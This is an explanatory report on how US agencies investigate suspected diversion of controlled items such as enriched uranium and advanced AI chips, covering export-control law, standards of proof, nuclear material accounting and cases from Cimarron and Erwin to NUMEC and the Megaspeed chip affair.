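# How governments investigate suspected diversion of controlled technology by private suppliers

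## What counts as diversion, and who can act on a suspicion of it?

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, place or purpose that its licence or the law does not allow. A controlled item is anything that a government allows only some people to have, or allows to be exported only under certain conditions. Examples include uranium enriched enough for a bomb, missile parts, very precise machine tools and, since 2022, the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence. In the United States, private firms make, process and resell many of these items, so the government rarely sees firsthand where they end up. It relies on licences, the firms' own records and occasional visits. When these conflict, officials have to work out whether any items ended up somewhere they shouldn't have, and who was responsible.

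### Diversion and what resembles it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses and polices exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its regulation on restricted foreign buyers, *License requirements that apply to entities*, treats diversion as sending items to uses or users at odds with US foreign policy or national security. Several other events can look like diversion to an outside observer.

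Accidental loss is not diversion, because nobody has sent the material anywhere. For example, a plant that dissolves and presses uranium leaves some of it in pipes, filters and waste drums, so its books show more uranium than anyone can measure. This gap is called the inventory difference.

When outsiders steal an item, the holder has not diverted it, because it left against the holder's will. In 2024, for example, the US Justice Department announced a case alleging that an employee of a state-owned Chinese defence company had spear-phished US scientists, meaning that he or she sent them targeted, deceptive e-mails.

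An unlicensed export breaks the law even when no unauthorized user obtains the item. In 2009, BIS's *Final Decision and Order* against Wayne LaFleur treated a vessel's trip from the United States to Cuba as an export, even if the vessel was there only temporarily. An unlicensed export is also a diversion when the item goes to someone who is not allowed to have it.

Most of the chip trade works through lawful resale. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), chip designers and server builders sell partly through a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, which sell to many small resellers around the world. A server can legally change hands three times before it reaches a data centre in Europe.

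What counts as diversion also changes with the law. Until November 2026, US rules generally barred the sale of advanced chips to China and to companies with headquarters there, but those companies could rent computing power from the same chips in data centres elsewhere, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. This may have defeated the purpose of the controls, but it was not in itself diversion. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips that a supplier knows are going to a data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips that were already installed abroad and never moved, if the data centre later begins to serve those customers.

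### Three bodies of law

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a private plant needs a licence to possess enriched uranium in quantity and must account for what it holds, even if none of it goes abroad. Nuclear law is therefore unusual in giving the regulator authority over a shortage inside a domestic factory.

Military goods come under the Arms Export Control Act and its regulations, known as ITAR. The State Department keeps a list of items designed for military use, and an exporter needs the department's permission to send a listed item, such as a missile guidance unit, to almost anyone abroad.

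The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, including advanced AI chips. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, so the same server may be exported freely to one customer but forbidden to another. The regulations also bind foreign resellers. Avellar and Grunewald quote the official formula that "the law follows the goods", but add that tracing goods through a foreign company's books may be impractical without that country's help. A January 2025 rule briefly gave model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, their own control category. BIS suspended enforcement of that rule within months, and the November 2026 rule removed the category, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

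### Who does what

These laws divide the work differently. Under the Atomic Energy Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, the FBI must investigate every alleged or suspected crime under the Act, and only the Attorney General may take a case to court. The nuclear regulator keeps administrative action, such as changing or revoking a licence. The FBI therefore investigates a suspected theft from a plant, although the regulator's officials know the plant's accounts best, and the investigation depends a good deal on when and how those officials hand the matter over. The FBI has had a separate class of case files for these crimes since 1946, according to the National Archives' *Classification 117*.

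BIS both regulates dual-use goods and enforces the rules on them. The enforcement powers printed alongside the U.S. Code's *Penalties* allow it to demand records, investigate at home and abroad, and make arrests, but the Justice Department handles prosecutions. Several agencies may be interested in the same shipment. In February 2023, Justice and Commerce set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which also includes the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and the Defense Department's criminal investigators.

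| Body | Its part in a suspected diversion | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission (until 1975); since then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and what is now the Energy Department | Licenses or oversees holders of nuclear material, checks their accounts, takes administrative action | Must leave crimes to the FBI and Justice |
| BIS | Licenses dual-use exports, checks end users, restricts buyers, investigates, seeks civil penalties | Cannot prosecute; works abroad only as far as the host country permits |
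| State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls | Licenses arms exports, has end-use checks made, brings civil cases | Relies on other agencies for criminal investigation |
| FBI | Investigates nuclear crimes, and export cases with a foreign-intelligence side | Cannot license goods or restrict buyers |
| Homeland Security Investigations | Investigates smuggling and illegal exports of arms and dual-use items | Cannot license goods or restrict buyers |
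| Justice Department | Decides on criminal charges, prosecutes, seeks extradition | Must persuade a court |
| Foreign authorities | Search, seize and arrest on their own territory; admit or refuse US agents | Apply their own law, which may not forbid what US law forbids |

The last row is important because diverted goods are usually abroad by the time anyone notices they are gone. American agents have no police powers in another country and need its consent to search there. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that Singaporean officials accompanied BIS agents on a June 2025 end-use check (a visit to confirm that exported items are with the declared user) at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Under BIS's regulation, a host government's sustained lack of cooperation with such checks can count towards restricting a company there, even if the company has done nothing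 to obstruct the check.

Foreign inquiries may also concern a different offence. *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025) reports that in 2025 Malaysia began examining whether a shipment of servers had broken Malaysian law, after the servers featured in a fraud case in Singapore. Singapore's case concerned fraud, while the US government was concerned with where the chips went. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to move US-made AI chips out of or through the country, which gave its officials a local rule to enforce.

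### How much proof each step needs

A government can act on suspected diversion without proving it, but how much evidence it needs depends on the action it wants to take.

Restricting a foreign buyer requires the least evidence. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom suppliers may not send covered US items without a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote (BIS, 2025). The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is low because it requires only reasonable cause, and a significant risk can suffice without any past act. Misleading inspectors during an end-use check can be enough. BIS cannot add US persons to the list, so against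 a domestic supplier it must use other means, such as a temporary denial order, which bars a party from US exports for a short period.

Commerce applied this test when it listed Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on 23 November 2026. It cited a significant risk that they could be involved in diverting advanced computing products, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. This was a statement of concern, not a finding that any of them had diverted a chip. Megaspeed had said a week earlier that it does lawful business and complies with US export controls, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that owns one of the six linked companies, called that company's listing erroneous and said it would contest it.

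A civil penalty requires more of BIS, which must give notice and the chance of a hearing and prove each charge by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the charge is more likely true than not. An administrative law judge hears the case and recommends an outcome, and the Under Secretary who heads BIS then decides. The hearing is not always a formality, even though the agency that brought the charge makes the final decision. In the case of BiB Industrie-Handel, a German trading firm, and its owner, recorded in BIS's *Export privileges, actions affecting*, the judge found seven charges proven and two not. BIS accepted the result, while the respondents continued to deny any wrongdoing.

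To win a conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused broke the rules "willfully", which in practice means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A grand jury needs only probable cause to indict, so an indictment does not establish guilt.

Suppose the evidence makes it 30% likely that a foreign buyer has been passing chips on to a forbidden user. The committee could reasonably restrict that buyer, but a judge would have to reject a civil charge. At 70%, the civil charge would succeed, but a jury in a criminal trial should still acquit. Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but a 30% chance of innocence is enough to create it. A government may therefore be entitled to block sales to a company for years without ever having enough evidence to convict anyone.

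Secret intelligence widens this gap. An intercepted call or an informant's report may well give the committee reasonable cause. The committee deliberates in private, and a company can ask for removal only after it has been listed. In a criminal trial, the defence may challenge the evidence, and witnesses normally have to appear and answer questions. The agency that intercepted the call may prefer losing the case to revealing how it did so. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge accept an unclassified summary in place of a classified document if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. If the government withholds something the judge considers necessary, the judge can dismiss the charge.

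Intelligence may also fail to address whether diversion occurred. In November 2026 CNN reported that intercepts had led to a classified memo to senior US officials, and that officials disagreed over evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited a Megaspeed executive who has since left. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion on this. China calls the accusation groundless. Even proof that the executive was recruited would not show that any chips had gone to China, which a prosecutor in a diversion case would have to show.

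### What the supplier knew

The firm that made or sold a missing item may be the culprit, a careless seller or the victim. The physical facts are often the same in all three cases, and the main difference is what the firm knew.

The EAR's definition of knowledge, which Export Law Blog reproduces, covers both certainty about a fact and awareness of a high probability of it. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of facts. BIS's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard. The change would have made it easier to hold careless sellers responsible, but the older wording remains.

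In practice, the standard works through red flags, which are facts about a sale that oblige the seller to inquire before shipping. Typical examples are a buyer who will not say what the goods are for and an order that does not fit the buyer's line of business. A seller may not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding such information, which BIS calls self-blinding. In May 2025 BIS published further red flags for advanced chips, drawn from diversion schemes it had identified. Under the rule of November 2026, a data centre's failure to provide enough information about its customers is also a red flag, which the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

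A supplier is a culprit if it ships despite what it knows. BIS's *Partial Remand and Final Denial Order* (2020) found that Nordic Maritime, a Singapore firm, had knowingly violated the regulations and made false statements, though this was a civil finding, not a conviction. A supplier is a victim if it loses the item to a thief, or to a buyer whose lies it missed despite honest checks. In 2023 the Justice Department accused a former Apple engineer of stealing thousands of documents with source code for the company's self-driving car technology, which would make Apple a victim.

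Careless sellers are harder to classify because the law treats their own exports differently from their customers' later shipments. Most civil violations involving a firm's own exports carry strict liability, as BIS held in the LaFleur decision, so the agency can fine a firm for an honest mistake without showing knowledge. Once a reseller has taken over the goods, the original supplier is liable for what happens to them only if it knew that the reseller meant to divert them. Nvidia and the server builders sell much of their output through intermediaries, so their liability depends largely on whether they had that knowledge. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client in the Megaspeed affair. Nvidia said that it had recently formed a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls. According to the Commerce and Justice departments,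 Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

Whose knowledge counts as the firm's is also unclear. When BIS charged Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge of illegal exports, Export Law Blog pointed out that the regulations do not settle when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something, or whether it knows whatever any of its employees knows. The question now matters to chip suppliers. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged method, which used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to replace machines that were already gone. If the allegations are true, the employer might be culpable through its executive's knowledge, careless in its supervision, or deceived by its own staff.

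## How is missing nuclear material noticed, and what happens when it is not found?

Most firms that sell controlled goods learn of a loss only when somebody tells them, but a firm that processes enriched uranium or plutonium has to check for losses on a fixed schedule by measuring what it holds and comparing the result with its records. The measured and recorded amounts almost never match, even when nobody has taken anything, so the regulator has to decide how large a gap must be before it investigates, and later whether to accept the firm's explanation.

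### The material balance

The basic tool is a subtraction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the same one to all the private plants it licenses, as the NRC's *Licensed Fuel Facility Status Report* (1982) explains:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount the plant should hold. "Shipments" covers everything that leaves the plant, including waste. The closing stock is the amount staff measure after they stop work. A positive result is an apparent loss, and a negative result is an apparent gain.

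Suppose a plant starts a period with 500 kg of uranium-235, receives 1,000 kg, ships 940 kg and then measures 540 kg on the premises. The shortfall is 500 + 1,000 − 940 − 540 = 20 kg. Its significance depends on how accurately the plant can measure. Every figure comes from a scale, a chemical sample or an instrument that reads radiation through the wall of a pipe, and the errors add up. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 8 kg and the plant investigates any difference above 16 kg, it would investigate this one. Measurement error alone would produce a shortfall this large in fewer than one inventory in a hundred.

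If someone has taken 25 kg, the measured difference will scatter around 25 kg instead of zero. The theft goes undetected only if errors lower the figure by 9 kg or more. That happens about 13% of the time, so the plant detects the theft in about 87% of cases. In a plant with ten times the error and an alarm threshold ten times higher, errors would have to add 135 kg to the missing 25 kg to trigger the alarm.

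| Error (one standard deviation) | Alarm set at | Chance of an alarm with nothing missing | Chance of an alarm with 25 kg missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 16 kg | 2% | 87% |
| 80 kg | 160 kg | 2% | 5% |

Lowering the alarm threshold in the larger plant does not help much. At 25 kg, the alarm would detect half of such thefts, but it would also go off in more than a third of periods when nothing was missing.

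The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear plants worldwide, uses 25 kg as its "significant quantity" for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is roughly the amount from which one must assume somebody could make a bomb. For plutonium the figure is 8 kg. These amounts are the same for every plant, but measurement error grows with the amount of material processed. An error of only 0.1% on 80 tonnes is 80 kg, so a large plant can measure very accurately and still fail to detect that enough uranium for a bomb is missing.

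These percentages assume that errors follow a bell curve and that the differences average zero when nothing is missing. The second assumption often fails. A scale that reads slightly high on every delivery makes a plant appear to lose uranium in every period, and repeating the measurement on the same scale won't reveal the fault. A thief who takes a small amount each period produces the same pattern. In the smaller plant, someone who took 5 kg in each of five periods would face about an 8% chance of an alarm each time. The chance of at least one alarm over the five periods would be about 36% if the errors were independent, compared with 87% if the thief took all 25 kg at once.

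The NRC also warned in the same report that even a difference of zero does not rule out theft, because a measurement error can offset the stolen amount. Cochran and Tamplin (1977) argued in *Mr. Conran's Allegations*, their congressional testimony for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, that any unaccounted-for material carries a presumption that diversion may have occurred. Since every working plant has some, that presumption would put all of them under constant suspicion. But Cochran and Tamplin had good grounds for objecting to official assurances that nothing was missing. They quoted an NRC task force, which had found that the uncertainties in accounting "do not permit absolute statements regarding diversion".

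### Where uranium goes when nobody has taken it

Missing material is most often still inside the plant's equipment. This material is called hold-up, and it stays unaccounted for until someone cleans out the equipment or measures the material through the equipment's walls. In 2016, workers at Westinghouse's fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina, found more uranium in a scrubber, a device that cleans air from the process, than the plant's limits for preventing an accidental chain reaction allowed, according to *Kudos to NRC for Lessons-Learned Review at Columbia Fuel Fabrication Facility* (Lochbaum, 2017).

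Hold-up can reach the size of a significant quantity. In April 1981 Babcock & Wilcox recorded an apparent gain of 25.5 kg of uranium-235 while decommissioning the former NUMEC plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania. The NRC attributed the gain to hold-up that the company had found, measured and added to its inventory account. Estimates of hold-up also depend on knowing where material collects. As staff learn this, they can find more hold-up at each inventory, even while the plant's total stock is falling.

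An accurate count needs an orderly shutdown with time for cleaning. Production lines at Erwin, Tennessee, stopped around the start of 2010 under an agreement with the regulator, without the usual clean-out before a measured inventory (NRC, 2010). Stopping a suspect plant at once may be safest, but it makes the next inventory less accurate.

Scrap is hard to measure because off-cuts, residues and failed batches are uneven, so a small sample may not represent the drum it came from. At Erwin, the company stored scrap through the 1960s with only rough estimates of its uranium content, and explained later shortages by saying that the missing uranium must be in the scrap. In 1976 and 1977, the regulator made the company recover the uranium from a whole warehouse of scrap.

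Waste matters even more to an investigator, because the plant deducts it before calculating the difference. In a survey of NUMEC, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, wrote that a plant first adjusted its books for normal operating losses and for discharges to sewers, stacks and burial grounds, and counted only what remained as unaccounted for. If a plant writes off 5 kg as process loss when it lost only 1 kg that way, 4 kg could leave the building without creating a difference. Until about 1976, the Erwin plant overstated how much uranium it discharged, and its inventories showed unexplained gains as a result.

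Mistakes in the records can also make material appear to be missing. In February 1981 Babcock & Wilcox's naval fuel plant at Lynchburg, Virginia, was short by 1,425 grams. The company traced 170 grams to weighing errors and 176 grams to an overstatement in the previous period. It suspected that it had also been understating the uranium in its liquid waste, an error that would have to account for the other three-quarters. General Atomic, at La Jolla, California, could explain only 140 grams of a 1,627-gram shortage that May. Neither case points to theft. Both are typical of such inquiries, in which the firm finds a few definite errors and attributes most of the rest to a plausible cause or leaves it unexplained.

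### What the US rules require

The strictest US rules apply to plants that may hold at least five "formula kilograms" of weapons-usable material. The NRC's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002) gives the example of 5 kg of uranium enriched to 20% or more. Plutonium counts 2.5 times as much, so 2 kg is enough.

In 1981 such plants had to take a full inventory every two months. *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations dating from 1987, allows an established plant six months between inventories but requires faster tests in between. At each stage of the process, a statistical test must have at least a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of five formula kilograms. The plant has three working days to detect the loss if the material is in the most sensitive category, and seven calendar days otherwise. Staff check a random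 sample of sealed and measured items to confirm that each is present and intact.

When a test raises an alarm, the plant must find the cause within a period the NRC has approved in advance. If it cannot, it must telephone the NRC, normally within 24 hours. If more than five formula kilograms appear to have been lost suddenly, the plant must suspend the affected processing unless stopping would hinder the inquiry. A continuous process may run for another 24 hours while staff look for clerical mistakes. The plant must also report within 24 hours that it has begun its alarm procedure.

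After a six-month inventory, the plant has 45 days to calculate the difference. It must investigate and report any difference that exceeds both 300 grams of uranium-235 and three times the standard error, and the NRC can order it to repeat the inventory. The standard error must stay below 0.1% of the active inventory, which is roughly the sum of the four terms in the balance. Those terms total 2,980 kg in the worked example, so the largest permitted standard error would be about 3 kg and the threshold about 9 kg. A loss of 25 kg would almost certainly exceed that threshold, but a loss of 5 kg would exceed it only about 9% of the time, so the faster tests are important for detecting smaller losses.

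The rules are looser for material of moderate strategic significance. They allow nine months between inventories and 60 days to calculate the result, and set an error limit of 0.125%, according to FindLaw's copy.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the plant may treat an alarm as resolved if it finds a clerical error that clearly caused the alarm, identifies an "assignable cause", or substantiates that no loss has occurred. An assignable cause need not be proven, so the rule allows the plant to close a case based on the most likely explanation.

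After each inventory, the plant also adjusts its books to match what it measured, so that the next period starts from a real figure. The shortage then drops out of the running total, and an investigator looking for a pattern years later has to add up the old differences. Government Executive's *IG* (2009) reports that the Energy Department's inspector general found officials had written off significant quantities of government-owned material held by private licensees, including 20.6 kg of enriched uranium, instead of investigating the discrepancies. The auditors could not establish accurate quantities and locations of material at 15 of the 40 facilities they reviewed.

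The rules require a plant's system for tracking nuclear material to detect false records made by any one employee, or by two who between them hold certain responsibilities for accounting and security. The system is much less likely to detect diversion by a firm's management as a whole, which some officials suspected at NUMEC. The firm itself weighs the uranium, takes the samples and keeps the books, and the regulator can check only a selection of that work.

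### Plutonium at Cimarron

Kerr-McGee, an Oklahoma energy company, made plutonium fuel at its Cimarron plant near Crescent. Its licence required it to close a material balance at least every 30 days. On 28 February 1974 the company told the regulator by telephone that its monthly inventory was 11.4 kg of plutonium short, according to the AEC's *Kerr-McGee Plutonium Facility February 1974 Material Unaccounted For (MUF) Quantity* (1974). That was more than the International Atomic Energy Agency's significant quantity for plutonium.

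The company took a new inventory between 1 and 11 March. It accounted for 10.1 kg by extensively cleaning out process equipment and re-evaluating earlier measurements, according to the AEC's *Notification of an Incident or Occurrence* (1974). About 1.3 kg remained unaccounted for. Plutonium recovered from equipment is stronger evidence than a revised measurement, because an inspector can weigh it. A revision reduces the shortage only on paper, and its credibility depends on whether the reason for it would have been convincing before the shortage appeared. Hold-up was still a reasonable explanation for most of the loss, because the company tested it within two weeks by opening the equipment.

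An AEC inspector also made a special unannounced visit from 11 to 15 March to examine the plant's physical protection, according to the agency's *RO Inspection Report No. 070-1193/74-024* (1974). The agency withheld his findings from the public. Another warning came in May, when the plant manager handed the AEC's inspector an internal memorandum headed "Report of Exposure" at the end of a security inspection. The AEC filed the inspector's account as *Possible Theft of SNM* (1974). SNM stands for special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium. A report of radiation exposure can raise the question of theft independently of the plant's material accounts.

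The case might have stayed obscure without Karen Silkwood, a technician and union activist at the plant who died in a car crash in November 1974. In January 1975 a Senate subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the government's inquiries. GAO (1975) addressed, among other questions, how much officials had told the public about unaccounted-for material, how much the nuclear agencies had told the FBI, and what had happened to documents in Silkwood's possession.

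Hold-up estimates can be checked against physical measurements if the plant is eventually dismantled. Sequoyah Fuels' *Determination of the quantity and locations of the plutonium retained* (1994) compared estimates made at Cimarron in 1976 with measurements taken during decommissioning. By then 18 years had passed, far too long for an investigator hoping to recover stolen material or question witnesses while they still remember.

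### Uranium at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services, then a subsidiary of Getty Oil, processed highly enriched uranium at Erwin for the US Navy's reactors. On 17 September 1979 it reported an inventory difference above its limit, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down (NRC 1979). The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Plant Reports Uranium Loss* put the apparent loss at 20 pounds (about 9 kg) or more and the limit for reporting and shutdown at 19.8 pounds. In June, Nuclear Fuel Services (1979) had told the commission that its May difference also exceeded the limit of error, a statistical margin that measurement error alone should stay within 19 times out of 20.

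Two days after the shutdown, officials briefed the commissioners behind closed doors. The transcript, the NRC's *Briefing on NFS-Erwin* (1979), omits many of the quantities but gives an unusually full account of an inquiry's first days. The expected measurement uncertainty was about 3 to 5 kg, too small to easily explain the shortage. But workers had gone on strike in April, and the salaried staff who ran the plant in 12-hour shifts until late July left more scrap than usual. The company asked for 11 extra days to process the scrap before reporting and got four, so it may have calculated its figures in a hurry.

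Earlier inventories had swung between gains and losses, and nobody knew why. NRC staff had built a regression model, a formula fitted to past data, that predicted the differences well from the amount of material in the plant, but they could not say what physical process it described. Jim Partlow, the staff member who presented the model, also noted that over several years the losses looked close to a straight line, as if a fairly constant amount went missing in every period. A biased instrument, an unmeasured waste stream or steady theft could each produce such a line, so the model's good predictions did not settle whether material was being stolen.

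Hold-up, the material left inside process equipment, was the obvious explanation, but the plant already measured it at 1,300 points every two months, with two people present, and the readings had stayed steady. Partlow conceded that there might be another point where it collected that nobody knew about.

By then the NRC had about 11 people on the site. One team checked the entry and exit records for the vaults and restricted areas and found no discrepancies. Others went through the containers, seals, waste records and shipments, and two customers checked what they had received. The NRC also arranged a survey flight to look for radioactive material outside the plant. Inspectors planned to take instruments into the lunch room, lockers and machine shops, partly because an insider might have hidden uranium on the premises to embarrass the company. The company's own staff redid the accounts while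 NRC staff watched.

The FBI stayed out of the case. William Dircks, who headed the NRC's safeguards office, told the commissioners that the bureau saw no reason yet to get involved and would do so only reluctantly. One commissioner, John Ahearne, asked what the NRC would do differently if it were fairly sure that someone had stolen the uranium. Dircks answered that he would call in the FBI. Another senior official, Victor Stello, wanted to assume a diversion at once and let the bureau try to disprove it, since nobody expected the accounting to explain the whole gap. But the results of a new inventory were 36 days away. Until the FBI joined, the NRC's staff could do little outside the site, and searching an employee's home would have required the employee's consent or a warrant. In practice the accounting came first, so any thief would have had more than a month's head start.

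The new inventory did not solve the case. On 14 December Dircks told the commissioners that his staff could not rule out theft or diversion and had "no real explanation" for the difference. He recommended revoking the licence. His words appear in a court brief that the environmental group attached to *Comments of Natural Resources Defense Council, on Reconsideration of 10 C.F.R. §2.700a* (1981). The group was suing the regulator and chose quotations that supported its case, but it took them from the official record.

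The commission kept the licence in force and, on 21 January 1980, allowed the plant to reopen with extra security and accounting measures. It also removed the requirement that the plant shut down when it found a significant difference and, according to NRDC, raised the permitted difference by at least half. Dircks had told the commissioners that the new conditions would not give assurance that the plant could account for its material accurately. Another official explained that the conditions were general because nobody knew what needed fixing.

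The plant reopened because the Navy needed the fuel, not because of anything in the material accounts. Even the environmental group accepted that the plant might have to run until the government could build a replacement. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wrote in dissent that a commercial plant with the same record would have lost its licence, and proposed that the Energy Department take over responsibility for this one. This would at least have given the decision to the part of government that depended on the supply. The sanction amounted to about four months of closure, and the company resumed work under easier limits on missing uranium.

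NRC inspectors made another special inspection from September to November 1980. The NRC (1980) told the company that this was again part of an effort prompted by an inventory difference. In the first half of 1981 Erwin's three inventories showed a loss of 5.1 kg, a gain of 1.9 kg and a loss of 5.5 kg, a net loss of about 8.7 kg of uranium-235. The NRC listed each as within "the limit set by the Commission", whereas for most other plants it cited the ordinary regulatory limit.

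The safeguards staff looked for a most likely explanation at Erwin, admitted that they had none and recommended the heaviest penalty available. The commission decided that the country could accept the uncertainty. That decision may have been defensible as a judgement about naval fuel, but it gave no grounds for believing that the uranium had stayed in the plant. In 1982 the NRC wrote more generally about its past inquiries into excessive differences, saying only that they had "not established" that anyone had stolen significant quantities.

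### Fuel rods at Millstone and Humboldt Bay

Losses from power reactors look different because a reactor's fuel comes in solid, countable pieces. Measurement error cannot explain a missing fuel rod, so either the records are wrong or somebody has moved the rod.

In November 2000, staff reviewing records at the closed Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut found they could not locate two spent fuel rods. Workers had removed the rods from a fuel assembly in the 1970s, and the last records of them dated from around 1980. The owner, Northeast Utilities, searched the storage pool, interviewed former workers and traced old shipments. In 2001 it concluded that the rods had most likely gone to a low-level waste site with other radioactive scrap, but no one excavated a site to confirm this. In 2002 the NRC fined the company $288,000.

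In 2004, Pacific Gas and Electric also found that fuel was missing at Humboldt Bay, a small reactor in northern California that had not run since 1976. Records showed that workers had cut three pieces about 18 inches long from a spent fuel rod in 1968, and the company could not find them. After searching the pool and its archives, it concluded in 2005 that the pieces were most likely still in the pool or had gone to a site licensed to take radioactive material. The NRC fined the company $96,000.

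The "most likely" explanation for missing material can still be probably wrong, because the phrase means only that it is more likely than each of the others. If an inquiry identifies four possible destinations for a rod, the most likely one might have only a 40% chance of being right. The company that lost the material also has an interest in the conclusion that it ended up at a licensed site.

Even so, it was reasonable to conclude at both reactors that nobody stole the fuel. Spent fuel is so radioactive that moving it requires heavy shielding and special equipment, and a thief without them would risk a fatal dose. The missing pieces also held far too little plutonium for a weapon. Investigators could therefore be fairly confident that nobody had diverted the fuel, even though they were much less sure which waste site it went to. Fresh highly enriched uranium of the kind processed at Erwin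 is only weakly radioactive, and a person can carry a few kilograms of it in a bag. The same missing paperwork would leave a much more serious doubt about that uranium, or about an AI chip, which is also countable and harmless to carry.

A licensee must know where its fuel is, so the NRC could fine both companies for losing track of it without showing where it went or that anyone had acted dishonestly. A prosecutor would have had no evidence for a diversion charge in either case.

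## What happened to the uranium missing from NUMEC, and why was the case never resolved?

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, or NUMEC, made reactor fuel in Apollo, a small town in Pennsylvania. In the winter of 1965–66 the AEC, then the nuclear regulator, concluded that the plant had lost 178 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and that about 94 kg of that loss was unexplained. The unexplained part was nearly four times the 25 kg that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. Some officials came to believe the uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons programme, while others thought the plant had lost it in waste, equipment and bad records. Neither side has proved its account, and prosecutors never charged anyone.

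Most of the documents on the case became public only decades later. In *The NUMEC Affair*, Roger Mattson, a former NRC official, summarises 42 released documents and argues that the evidence for a diversion is strong but not incontrovertible. He has long argued for the diversion theory, so his summaries of what officials wrote are safer to rely on than his guesses about the passages the CIA has blacked out.

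### A plant that could not trace its uranium

Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had helped develop the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, founded NUMEC in 1957. The plant turned uranium hexafluoride from enrichment plants into oxides and carbides for reactor fuel, and it recovered uranium from scrap. Until 1964 only the government could legally own enriched uranium, so NUMEC held its stock on lease or, mostly, under fixed-price contracts with the AEC and its contractors. By the end of 1966 it had received about 21,750 kg of uranium-235 and shipped about 19,865 kg, according to the General Accounting Office (1967), which audited the plant's accounts for Congress.

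The AEC had decided in 1955 not to impose accounting rules on firms like NUMEC. It reasoned that a prudent business would look after material it had to pay for if lost, and that heavy criminal penalties would deter theft. This policy gave firms a reason to avoid waste, but it offered much less protection against a firm that was willing to pay for what it lost, or that had a foreign customer willing to pay.

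AEC surveyors alternately criticised and praised NUMEC. In October 1960 they told it to find out where in the plant its losses occurred, and in 1961 they said they were satisfied. In 1962 a team from headquarters found that the ledgers were incomplete and that NUMEC had taken no inventory between March 1961 and May 1962. After a one-day visit in February 1963, the AEC's Oak Ridge office called the firm's progress "very commendable". A year later the same office found mislabelled containers, uranium from separate contracts mixed together and, on some contracts, more uranium than the firm had recorded. It threatened to stop deliveries but did not.

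The shortage came to light through a contract that began in September 1962, when Westinghouse's Astronuclear Laboratory hired NUMEC to make fuel material for a nuclear rocket engine. NUMEC received about 1,013 kg of uranium-235 and delivered about 713 kg in finished product, so it had to return the other 300 kg or pay for it. In September 1964 an Oak Ridge inventory showed an 88 kg uranium shortage on this contract. Work was still under way during the count, so the AEC gave NUMEC time to sort out its accounts. The AEC then agreed to a delay while a new accounting officer settled in, and in December the two sides cancelled the audit.

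NUMEC could not settle its bill when it came due in April 1965 and asked to move the remaining balance to a different agreement. The AEC insisted on a physical inventory first. That count, dated 30 April, put the loss on the contract at about 53 kg of uranium-235, compared with the 33 kg NUMEC had declared. The AEC required the count because of an overdue account rather than a suspicion of theft, and by then the uranium could have been gone for years.

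NUMEC rejected the AEC's figure. It argued that about 700 used air filters held a substantial amount of uranium, and it dug up two waste pits from 1962 and 1963 while AEC staff watched. The pits yielded about 7.4 kg, so the firm had been burying more uranium than it thought, but this was only a small part of the shortage.

In November 1965 a team from AEC headquarters tried to work out how much uranium the plant had lost since 1957. Its total was 178 kg, 29 kg more than NUMEC had reported. The team attributed 84.2 kg to known losses, such as waste and discharges, and could not explain the other 93.8 kg. It had estimated the 84.2 kg partly from records and partly by judgement, so the split between explained and unexplained losses was uncertain. The remaining stock also included scrap that the team could not sample properly.

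Investigators trying to trace the loss inside the plant found that foremen had kept the slips recording each movement of uranium and that some slips had never reached the ledger. Supervisors had also thrown out many production records during a clean-up at the time of a strike in early 1964, which the AEC described as inadvertent. Discarding the records would have helped a thief, but a badly run factory could easily have done it by accident.

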